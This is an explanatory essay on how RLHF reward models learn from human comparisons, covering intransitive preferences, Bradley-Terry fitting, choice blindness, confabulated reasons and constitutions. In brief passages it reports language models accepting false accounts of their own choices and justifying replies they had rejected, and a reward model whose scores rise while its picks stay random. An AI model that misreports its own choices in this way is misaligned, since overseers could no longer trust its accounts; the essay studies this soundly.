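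In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. For the main session, Tversky kept the 15 of 36 students who seemed to be using a threshold. Their choices were circular for 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with about 20% expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes vary their choices.

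### The case that preferences are transitive after all

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's standard can make consistent people look inconsistent. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices form a circle on average, although her ranking is transitive every day.

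Rankings that change like this still obey a limit. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time. On those occasions a transitive ranking also puts A above C, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Five gambles give 20 such inequalities, and a mixture of rankings can explain the choice probabilities if and only if all 20 hold.

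Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by more than chance could easily explain, and a second was borderline at p = 0.05. The student with the striking percentages above broke six inequalities, but by margins that sampling variation could produce (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles, one of them Tversky's with updated prizes. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two broke the inequalities significantly, both from the same person. A 5% test would produce two or three such results by chance.

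So there is little evidence that people keep choosing in the same circle, but they could still be using rules of thumb. Elimination by aspects passes the test because, as Tversky showed, it is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random and following it. A threshold rule can also pass if people use it only some of the time. For example, if someone used Tversky's rule on half the trials and chose the option with the better chance of winning on the rest, their choices would satisfy all 20 inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but argue that the transitive model is simpler.

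Circles appear more readily with other gambles, so whether people choose in circles seems to depend heavily on the options. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payouts. A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and so does B against C, and C against A. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and report that circles can be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences with random variation.

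Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, a single score may not describe the data. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. The professor's odds are 2 to 1 in each case, so they multiply to 8. A learner that ignored the day of the week would predict 50% for every pair, so in her case the remedy is to record the day.

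### What a Bradley-Terry model learns from a circle

If a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of the three medical replies from the annotator with the 10-point threshold, each reply wins every comparison against one rival and loses every comparison against the other. The model therefore gives all three the same score. It predicts that she is equally likely to choose either reply in any pair, although she always picks the same one.

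Unequal numbers produce a worse error. Replies from the same chatbot are often similar, so the developer may have few comparisons between replies as different as P and R. Suppose there are 100 comparisons of P with Q, 100 of Q with R, and only 20 of P with R. Fitting stops when the number of wins the model predicts for each reply equals the number it actually had. P won 20 times, all against R. If the scores are −s, 0 and s, then

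100 / (1 + exp(s)) + 20 / (1 + exp(2s)) = 20,

which gives s of about 1.45.

| Pair | Annotator's choice | Comparisons | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Always Q | 100 | Q, 81% |
| Q and R | Always R | 100 | R, 81% |
| P and R | Always P | 20 | R, 95% |

The model is most confident about the one pair it gets wrong. The developer might not notice, because the model still picks the winner in 200 of the 220 comparisons, or 91%. If the chatbot produced the three replies equally often before reinforcement learning and the penalty weight λ is 0.5, it will produce R, the least accurate reply, almost 95% of the time afterward.

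The result depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer happened to collect. If the same annotator, using the same rule, had made 20 comparisons between P and Q and 100 for each of the other pairs, P would have had the highest score and Q the lowest.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. Apart from constants, the error that Bradley-Terry training minimises is

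the sum over pairs of (how often the pair appears) × (the mismatch between the real choice probability and the model's).

The mismatch is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities agree. If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, training on enough data will recover the right probabilities. Otherwise training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, and which model is closest depends on how often each pair appears. In the example, only 9% of the comparisons are between P and R, so the model fits that pair poorly in order to fit the others better.

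More data can't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial data whose true choice probabilities they knew. When the data fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the data didn't fit, the error only fell from 10.2 to 6.6.

They also describe how to check whether the Bradley-Terry model suits a dataset. The model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing replies come from independent sources, such as one generator of good replies and another of bad ones. It may be a poor choice if someone writes each winning reply by editing the losing one, because the winner then depends on the loser.

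The choice of comparisons also matters with real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions. The models trained on the two datasets that concentrate on safety were 74% and 75% accurate, compared with 78% and 82% for the others. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how well the training comparisons covered those in the test. Another reward model had labelled the test pairs, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. In our example, better coverage would mean more comparisons of P with R. The model would then no longer rank R far above P, but it would give all three replies nearly the same score.

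### When a third option changes the choice

Bradley-Terry models also assume that a choice between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, a principle called independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews how well people obey such principles and points out that this one implies the majority version of transitivity that Tversky tested.

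The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982, challenges the assumption that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. Suppose annotators divide evenly between a short, precise reply and a long, friendly one. The developer then adds a third reply, which is also long and friendly but plainly worse than the second, so nobody should want it. If the second reply's share rises from 50% to 60%, the third has made it more attractive, perhaps because it is now clearly better than one of the alternatives.

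Elimination by aspects can't explain this. If people follow rankings, anyone who ranks the friendly reply first among three must also rank it above the precise reply when those are the only two. Adding an option can therefore make people choose the friendly reply less often, but never more often. People would produce the effect if they looked for an option that clearly beats another and chose it.

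Researchers disagree about how common the effect is outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, and separately Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn, reported that it often failed to appear, particularly when people saw pictures or verbal descriptions instead of tables of numbers. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that one option is inferior and don't already strongly prefer one of the others. Both sides could be right, since a table of numbers makes those conditions easier to meet.

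Chatbot replies are more like descriptions than tables, so the effect may be weak in annotation. But OpenAI's annotators ranked several replies at once, and the researchers treated each pair as if annotators had seen it alone. A developer could test that assumption by showing some annotators only the pair and others the pair with a poor third reply.

### Learning without a single score

A preference model can represent a circle if it takes two replies as input and predicts which one will win, instead of scoring each separately. The only requirement is that swapping the order of the replies doesn't change the prediction, so the probabilities of Q beating P and of P beating Q must add up to 1. With enough data on each pair, the model could learn all three of our annotator's choices correctly, even if the developer had sampled the pairs unevenly.

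There is no longer a highest score, so it is unclear what to train the chatbot to do. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two chatbots, each trained to produce replies that the preference model predicts people will prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither chatbot can do better by changing its own replies. A chatbot at the equilibrium wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.

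With our annotator, a chatbot that always gave R would lose every time to one that always gave P. A chatbot that gave P, Q and R a third of the time each couldn't be beaten on average, because any opposing reply would win against one, lose to another and tie with itself. The proportions change when some preferences are stronger than others. If Q beats P 60% of the time, R beats Q 60%, and P beats R 90%, the equilibrium is to give Q two thirds of the time and P and R one sixth each. Q gets the largest share because it loses only to R, which is risky to give because it loses heavily to P. If one reply beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that reply every time, as a chatbot maximising a score would.

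This approach has several drawbacks. A set of 1,000 candidate replies needs only 1,000 scores but forms 499,500 pairs. Training can also cycle, moving the chatbot from P to Q to R and back to P, unless the developer slows or averages its changes. And if the chatbot uses a mixture of three replies, users with the same medical question get different answers, which may be worse for them than any consistent policy.

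Some newer models lessen the first drawback by giving each reply several numbers instead of one. Suppose reply A has coordinates (a₁, a₂) and reply B has (b₁, b₂). If the model uses a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ instead of the difference in scores, it can place P, Q and R at equal distances around a circle, so that each beats the next. Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a model of this type in 2024 and reported that it learned circular preferences on which Bradley-Terry models do no better than guessing. They also reported higher accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summarising text, where a language model judge preferred the best versions to a standard RLHF baseline. We can't tell from either result how often human annotators have circular preferences that are worth representing.

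### Annotators' shortcuts

An annotator paid by the item can't check every claim in a long medical reply. She may judge it by its length, its confident tone, its headings or whether it agrees with the user. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that an assertive style skewed annotators' judgements of factual errors, making replies seem more accurate than they were.

A rule of thumb may express what a person wants, or it may be a proxy that she uses because it usually goes with what she wants. A confident tone could be a good proxy for accuracy among replies by doctors, who tend to sound unsure when they are unsure. But a chatbot that learns from her choices can learn to sound confident without having the knowledge to be accurate.

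As with friendly replies, a developer can test the preference for confident replies by telling annotators which replies contain errors and seeing whether they still prefer the confident ones. To test the preference for longer replies, the developer could add sentences that contain no new information. Annotators who choose longer replies for their detail should stop choosing them once they notice the padding.

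Better information about accuracy can also show what the annotator with the 10-point threshold wants. Like Tversky's employer, she may ignore small gaps in accuracy because she doesn't trust her own estimates. With a reliable fact-checking tool, her threshold might fall to 5 points. She would then choose P over Q, Q over R and P over R, so her preferences would no longer form a circle and P would rank first. The Bradley-Terry model trained on her earlier choices ranked P last, and the Nash equilibrium gave it only a third of the time. If her threshold stays at 10 even with the tool, she does care more about warmth than about 6 points of accuracy.

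To run this test, the developer must first estimate the threshold, which takes relatively few comparisons. In his experiment with college applicants, Tversky had each student make 45 choices. For each possible threshold, he counted the choices consistent with ignoring smaller gaps in intellectual ability and following larger ones, then picked the threshold with the highest count. For one student, it was 9 percentile points. A developer could do the same by varying the accuracy gap while holding the warmth gap fixed. Choices should change suddenly at the threshold under a lexicographic semiorder, but gradually under a weighted score with some noise.

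People may also disagree with the results of their own rules. None of the students in that experiment had realised that their choices were circular, and some firmly denied it. When Tversky showed one student his circular choices, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably used it before.

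## Preferences as verbal reasoning

Tversky's student called the threshold rule reasonable only after Tversky had explained it to him. He may have recognised a rule he had used, or he may have accepted a sensible account of choices he couldn't otherwise explain. The same doubt applies to any reason an annotator gives. She may prefer one medical reply because she noticed that it names its sources and decided that sources matter for medical questions. Or she may prefer it for its friendly opening, and think of the sources only when someone asks her why she chose it. A developer who collects her reason learns what she wants if the reason produced her preference, but may learn only what she considers a good reason if it justifies a preference she already had.

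### Reasons that lead to a choice

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposes that people facing a hard decision look for reasons that would settle it and that they could defend to themselves and others. It cites a 1975 experiment in which Paul Slovic showed people two gift packages of cash and coupons, with one amount missing. Each person filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive, and a week later chose between them. In that choice, 88% took the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons, although people who compared overall value should have split about evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would estimate a utility gap of 1.99 between packages that people had made equally attractive.

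In their best-known example, 170 people imagined serving on a jury that had to give one divorced parent sole custody of a child. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems, a very active social life and a lot of work-related travel. Half the participants said which parent should get custody, and the other half said which parent should not.

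| | Award custody | Deny custody |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 36% | 45% |
| Parent B | 64% | 55% |

Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so the percentage of people who award Parent B custody and the percentage who deny it should add up to about 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir and colleagues suggest that people look for advantages when they choose and for drawbacks when they reject, and that Parent B has more of both. Suppose a juror scores B's advantages at 5 and drawbacks at 4, scores A's at 1 each, and subtracts drawbacks from advantages. If she halves the drawbacks when choosing, B gets 3 and A gets 0.5, so she awards B custody. If she halves the advantages when rejecting, B gets −1.5 and A gets −0.5, so she denies B custody.

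If annotators judged replies this way, the scores would depend on whether annotators were asked which reply to keep or which to delete. With the jury's percentages, a Bradley-Terry model would score B 0.58 above A for the first question and A 0.20 above B for the second.

Others have had trouble repeating the custody result. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, reran the original problems and found no overall effect. A large 2018 project, listed in FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Choosing versus rejecting*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the meaning of the descriptions has changed. On a scale from −5 to 5, people now rate all five of Parent A's supposedly neutral qualities as positive, from 1.24 for an average income to 2.62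 for a relatively stable social life. With new descriptions that matched the original design, 71% awarded custody to Parent B and 57% denied it. With a second new version, the figures were 67% and 52%.

Their defence is reasonable, since they rated the descriptions and registered their plans before running the new studies. But the originator of the theory helped choose the new descriptions, so it would be better if an independent group chose them next time. Chandrashekar and colleagues found evidence for a rival explanation called accentuation, which *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) defends. On this account, people give all differences more weight when they choose than when they reject. That would make Parent B's percentages add up to more than 100 if B is the better parent overall. But it wouldn't lead most people to deny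 B custody, because most should still favour the better parent under either question. The 57% in the first new version is therefore hard for accentuation to explain, since a sample of 280 people would rarely show such a majority if opinion were evenly split. The 52% in the second is too close to even to be evidence either way.

People who decide by looking for reasons should also put off a decision when no reason settles it. In one of the studies Shafir and colleagues describe, students imagined a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player for $99. When it was the only offer, 66% would buy it and 34% would wait. When the shop also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 27% would buy each player and 46% would wait, because the second good offer gave them a reason to hesitate. If people simply took whatever had the highest value, adding an offer could not make more of them wait. When an inferior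 Aiwa at $105 replaced the good one, the Sony's share rose to 73%, because the comparison gave people a reason to buy it. This is the attraction effect from the previous section.

A second bargain might also suggest that good deals are common and worth waiting for. To rule this out, the researchers offered students real pens in exchange for $1.50 they had just earned. When the offer was one metal pen, 75% took it, but only 47% gave up the money when they could choose between that pen and two plastic pens.

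Uncertainty can take away people's reason for choosing something even when it doesn't affect what they want. Students imagined being offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii after a hard exam. Of those told they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told they had failed. But of those who didn't yet know the result, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to delay the decision until they knew. Students who have passed can see the trip as a reward, and those who have failed can see it as a consolation, but those still waiting for the result have neither reason to go.

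These experiments don't show that people reason in words when they choose. Shafir and colleagues use "reasons" for any factors that affect a decision, whether or not the person can recognise or express them. Their closest evidence of verbal reasoning is a 1989 study by Simonson, in which people described their thinking as they chose. Participants mentioned that one option clearly beat another or that the middle option was a compromise, and the attraction effect grew when they expected to have to justify their choice. Telling annotators that they will have to explain their choices may therefore change which reply they choose.

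### Reasons that come afterwards

The classic evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

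Forgetting can't explain all such errors. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". When the students were later asked to name a detergent, those who had learned this pair were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide.

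A confabulation is a sincere explanation of a choice that does not describe what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson chose their cases because they expected people to be wrong about them, so we can't infer from their results how often ordinary explanations are confabulations. Identical stockings are an especially hard case because nothing about them could justify preferring one pair. But the researchers' predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. Both groups may well have been guessing from the same common-sense ideas about why people choose things.

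*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study does not discredit introspection about deciding. It says critics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with later reasoning or recollection. A shopper could be right that she compared the stockings for quality but wrong about why the right-hand pair seemed better. This argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a reward model has to predict what the annotator will choose when the replies change, and for that the developer needs to know the causes of the annotator's choices.

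Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect confabulation in individual people. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such rounds (13%), and in at most 26% when every sign of detection was counted, including those in interviews afterwards. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different.

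The researchers call this choice blindness. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice survived. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and real choices. Chatbot developers therefore can't assume that a confident, specific rationale is true.

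### When giving reasons changes the preference

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether asking for reasons can also change what people choose. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and half wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and was unexpectedly offered one to take home.

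Asking students for their reasons first reduced the share who took one of the paintings from 20 of 21 to 14 of 22. When another experimenter phoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words. A student who likes a Monet might find it easier to say that haystacks are boring than to say what attracts her, and then adopt the opinion that her reasons imply. Over the following weeks her original feeling returns, and she regrets her choice.

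Even among students who took a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied. This doesn't quite fit the explanation above, because they had made the same kind of choice as most of the others. The difference may be due to chance, since the two groups had only 14 and 19 students. It might also mean that analysing a preference makes people enjoy what they chose less, even when it doesn't change their choice.

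*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), an earlier study of strawberry jams, found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than students who didn't. But disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, which is why the poster study measured later satisfaction.

Deliberation can still help annotators. Wilson and colleagues expect reasons to mislead most when people know little about a subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a contrary reason comes to mind. They cite a study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot. Deliberation should help most when the important qualities are easy to name and check, such as whether a medical reply gives the right dose. It's riskier for a poem or a condolence letter, where an annotator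 may find it easier to criticise a clumsy line than to say why the whole piece moved her.

A developer could test, for each type of task, whether asking annotators for reasons first makes their preferences less stable. One group would choose between replies straight away, another would write reasons first, and both would judge the same replies again a few weeks later. If the reasons group changed its mind more often, asking for reasons first would be adding a temporary effect to the data. The later judgement isn't necessarily right, but a preference that disappears within a month is a poor training target.

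### Wu's swapped replies

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in the task that RLHF annotators do. Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public training dataset. In half the rounds, Wu then showed one reply on a second page, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked why it was better. In four of those rounds, it was the reply the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the other reply or indicate which reply had been on the left.

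Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 rounds, so 91% of swaps went undetected. Wu then compared each explanation with both replies to see which one it described.

| What the explanation showed | Rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| It described the reply she had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| It described the reply she had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| It was too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

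One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose a reply about the devil's association with the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and she praised it as "specific and accurate".

The sample is small and Wu is the only author, so other researchers should repeat the experiment. Wu's range of 86% to 94% for the rate of undetected swaps treats the 200 rounds as independent, but all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. Language models first classified the explanations, although Wu checked the results by hand. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not her choice, so someone who was suspicious but wanted to finish and get paid would count as blind to it. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine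 people described them in a final questionnaire without having objected to any.

The result is also better evidence about explanations than about labels. Participants clicked before the swap, so the dataset would have recorded their real choices. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. An annotator can clearly prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and still forget a moment later which it was. Among the explanations specific enough to match to a reply, 62% described the reply the participant had really chosen, which suggests that many participants remembered something about their choice. They may still not have known what caused it, since someone who picked a reply for its length could remember and praise its content.

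Wu argues more broadly that annotators' preferences depend on how the developer asks for them. A researcher could test whether the labels themselves are unstable by showing people the same pairs again later, without any swaps, and counting how often their choices change. Wu leaves this for future work. The experiment's most relevant figure is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but this measures disagreement between people and doesn't show that any one person is inconsistent.

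Swaps could still affect later labels. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices. If an annotation tool showed people the wrong reply by mistake and asked them to defend it, their next judgements might change too.

### What wrong labels would do

Wu also trained reward models on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. For a small model, the average score gap between winning and losing replies halved when 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. The models' accuracy at picking the original winner changed much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

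The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose annotators prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39 between their scores. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.49. The model gives A a much smaller lead but still ranks it first, and will do so until half the labels are reversed. A developer who checks only how often the model picks the winner won't see the change.

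Reversed labels shrink the gaps for strong preferences more than the gaps for weak ones. With 30% of labels reversed, the gap for a 95% preference falls from 2.94 to 0.75, about a quarter of its original size, while the gap for the 80% preference keeps about a third. The chatbot would then give too little weight to what annotators agree on most. The developer could correct for the shrinkage by reducing λ, the penalty weight in reinforcement learning, only if every gap shrank by the same factor.

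It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely in close calls. But the evidence for this comes from language models, because the experiment with people didn't measure how strong their preferences were.

In another test, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels reversed, the chosen replies were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. This was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the useless model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching them would have seen what looked like steady progress. The model also tended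 to give longer replies higher scores, although nothing in the reversed labels favoured them.

All these errors are simulated. To apply the results to real data, we would need to know how many labels are already wrong. Wu estimates 10–15%, because researchers agreed with annotators on about 63% of this dataset. But if both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. Some of the disagreement may also reflect differences in taste, which aren't errors.

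Language models are not an easy replacement for human annotators. Wu tested 15 of them by letting each choose between two replies and then calmly telling it that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false report, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of false reports to accepting 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly all of them. When Wu stated their choice correctly but told them to reconsider it, most models changed their answer, with the median model doing so 91% of the time.

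### Learning from written reasons

Despite these problems, written reasons can contain information that clicks don't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a learner should model the evaluative concepts people use when they decide. An annotator who calls a reply "condescending" describes its tone and says what is wrong with it. A click against the reply wouldn't distinguish that complaint from many others.

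A stated reason could help in the earlier example where clicks couldn't show whether annotators wanted warmth or accuracy. If an annotator writes that she chose a reply because it was correct, a learner can attribute more of the score to accuracy. How much more depends on how often people give that reason when it isn't why they chose the reply.

Suppose half of annotators choose responses for accuracy and half for warmth. Those who choose for accuracy give "accuracy" as their reason 90% of the time and "warmth" 10% of the time. Those who choose for warmth say "accuracy" 60% of the time, because it sounds like a better reason, and "warmth" 40% of the time. An annotator who says "accuracy" then has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of having chosen for accuracy, only slightly above the 50% we would assume without hearing a reason. One who says "warmth" has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of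 having chosen for warmth. A learner should therefore give more weight to reasons that people have little motive to invent.

The developer can estimate these rates by pointing out errors to annotators who said "accuracy" and seeing whether they change their choices, as in the earlier test of confident replies. This tests their stated reason without relying on introspection.

Some methods use written comments without needing them to be true explanations of a person's preference. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues described one in which a person comments on what is wrong with a reply, a language model writes several revisions, and the developer trains the model on the revision that best follows the comment. If the person says that a summary omits the main point, it doesn't matter much whether this was what first made her dislike it, because the developer can show her the revised summary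 and ask if it's better.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead rewards a model for writing critiques that resemble human ones. But if annotators say "accurate" when they mean "friendly", the model can learn to do the same, and its critiques will look reasonable to anyone who checks them.

Asking annotators for reasons before they click may influence their choice, as it did with the posters, while reasons written afterward can't change the choice but may be confabulations. Wu recommends requiring annotators to state their criteria before choosing, which would make their decisions easier to check. The poster study is a reason to try this on a small group first and compare the group's choices with those of annotators who just click.

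### Interviews and values

An annotator's written reason explains one choice, but an interviewer can ask about many at once, including ones that haven't come up yet. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person about what she wants and another system uses the transcript to predict her judgements. For example, a news service could ask whether she wants to read about an election in a country she has never visited. She might say yes, if the result affects trade, a condition that would take many clicks to discover. The researchers reported that the interviews took people less effort than writing instructions or labelling examples, and were often more informative.

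They also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is useful if the person would have cared about those considerations anyway, but the interview may also create the preference it records. A question like "Would you want to avoid sensational stories?" practically supplies the answer, and a persuasive model might talk her into a new opinion. If she judges test cases right after the interview, her answers may match the transcript because she is trying to be consistent with what she just said. A fairer test would use choices she made before the interview, or in ordinary use a few weeks later.

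Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose using interviews to find the values behind people's opinions. Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion. A language model asks a participant what the chatbot should pay attention to, and summarises the answer as a value on a card. The value on one card might be noticing whether the user is afraid of someone, and the value on another might be noticing whether she has anyone to talk to. Other participants then say whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgements link the cards into a graph that shows which values people consider wiser in each situation.

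Two people who disagree about abortion might both think a chatbot should notice that a user is frightened, yet choose different replies, and their clicks couldn't show what they agree on. Most participants in a US trial felt that the process had represented them well, but people can feel well represented by a summary that is wrong. Wu cites choice-blindness studies of moral attitudes in which people noticed only a third to a half of the answers that researchers had reversed, and defended positions they had not taken. Interview participants could likewise approve a card summarizing their views because it sounds wise and the model says it is theirs. Researchers could measure this by sometimes showing people a card from someone else's interview and counting how many object.

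### Written constitutions

Developers can also write down the principles. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of written principles. The model then judges which of two replies follows a principle better, and these judgements replace human judgements of harmlessness in training a preference model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for its principles and relies less on a list of rules.

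A written principle can cover requests no annotator has ever seen, and people outside the company can read it and disagree with it. Confabulation is also less of a problem when people write principles, because they are proposing how the model should behave rather than explaining a past choice. But the principles may not match what the writers or anyone else would choose in a particular case. Someone who endorses "always be honest" may still prefer a gentler, less honest reply when a user asks about her dead father's last hours.

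In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Arduin Findeis and colleagues work in the other direction, from choices to principles. A language model reads a set of human comparisons and proposes short principles that might explain them. The researchers keep those that help another model reproduce the annotators' choices. This can reveal a bias that no annotator would admit to, such as a preference for longer replies. But a principle can help reproduce the choices without having caused them. If longer replies are usually more detailed, "choose the more detailed reply" and "choose the longer reply" will fit the choices about equally well, and a language model may propose the first because it sounds better.

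A similar problem arises when a model applies a principle. In a pilot study, Wu told DeepSeek-V3 that it had chosen a reply it had actually rejected. In one case, the model had called the reply "unhelpful and repetitive" but then praised it as focused, clear and relevant. A model that can justify choosing either reply by its helpfulness could also justify either choice by a constitution. Developers can check for this by giving the model pairs in which the principle favours one reply and length or tone favours the other. A model that keeps choosing the longer or friendlier reply while citing the principle is not basing its choices on that principle.

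## Preferences formed at the moment of asking

An annotator who praises a reply she rejected may have forgotten her choice, or she may never have had a settled preference between the two replies. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference while they answer, especially when the options are unfamiliar or require them to trade one good thing for another. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference, which people put together from whatever considerations stand out at that moment.

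Slovic did not claim that all preferences are formed at the moment of asking. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for years doesn't have to work out whether she prefers it to coffee. But where his thesis holds, the elicitation helps to cause the preference it is supposed to measure.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If people look up their preferences in memory, any two sensible ways of asking should give the same ranking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of bets like this one.

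| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Students first chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet, so random error can't explain the result.

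No utility function fits such a student, because her choice implies that the safe bet has the higher utility, while her prices imply that the long shot does. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a question about price directs her attention to the amounts of money, so she starts from the $16 prize and adjusts downwards too little. When she chooses, she gives more weight to the chance of winning.

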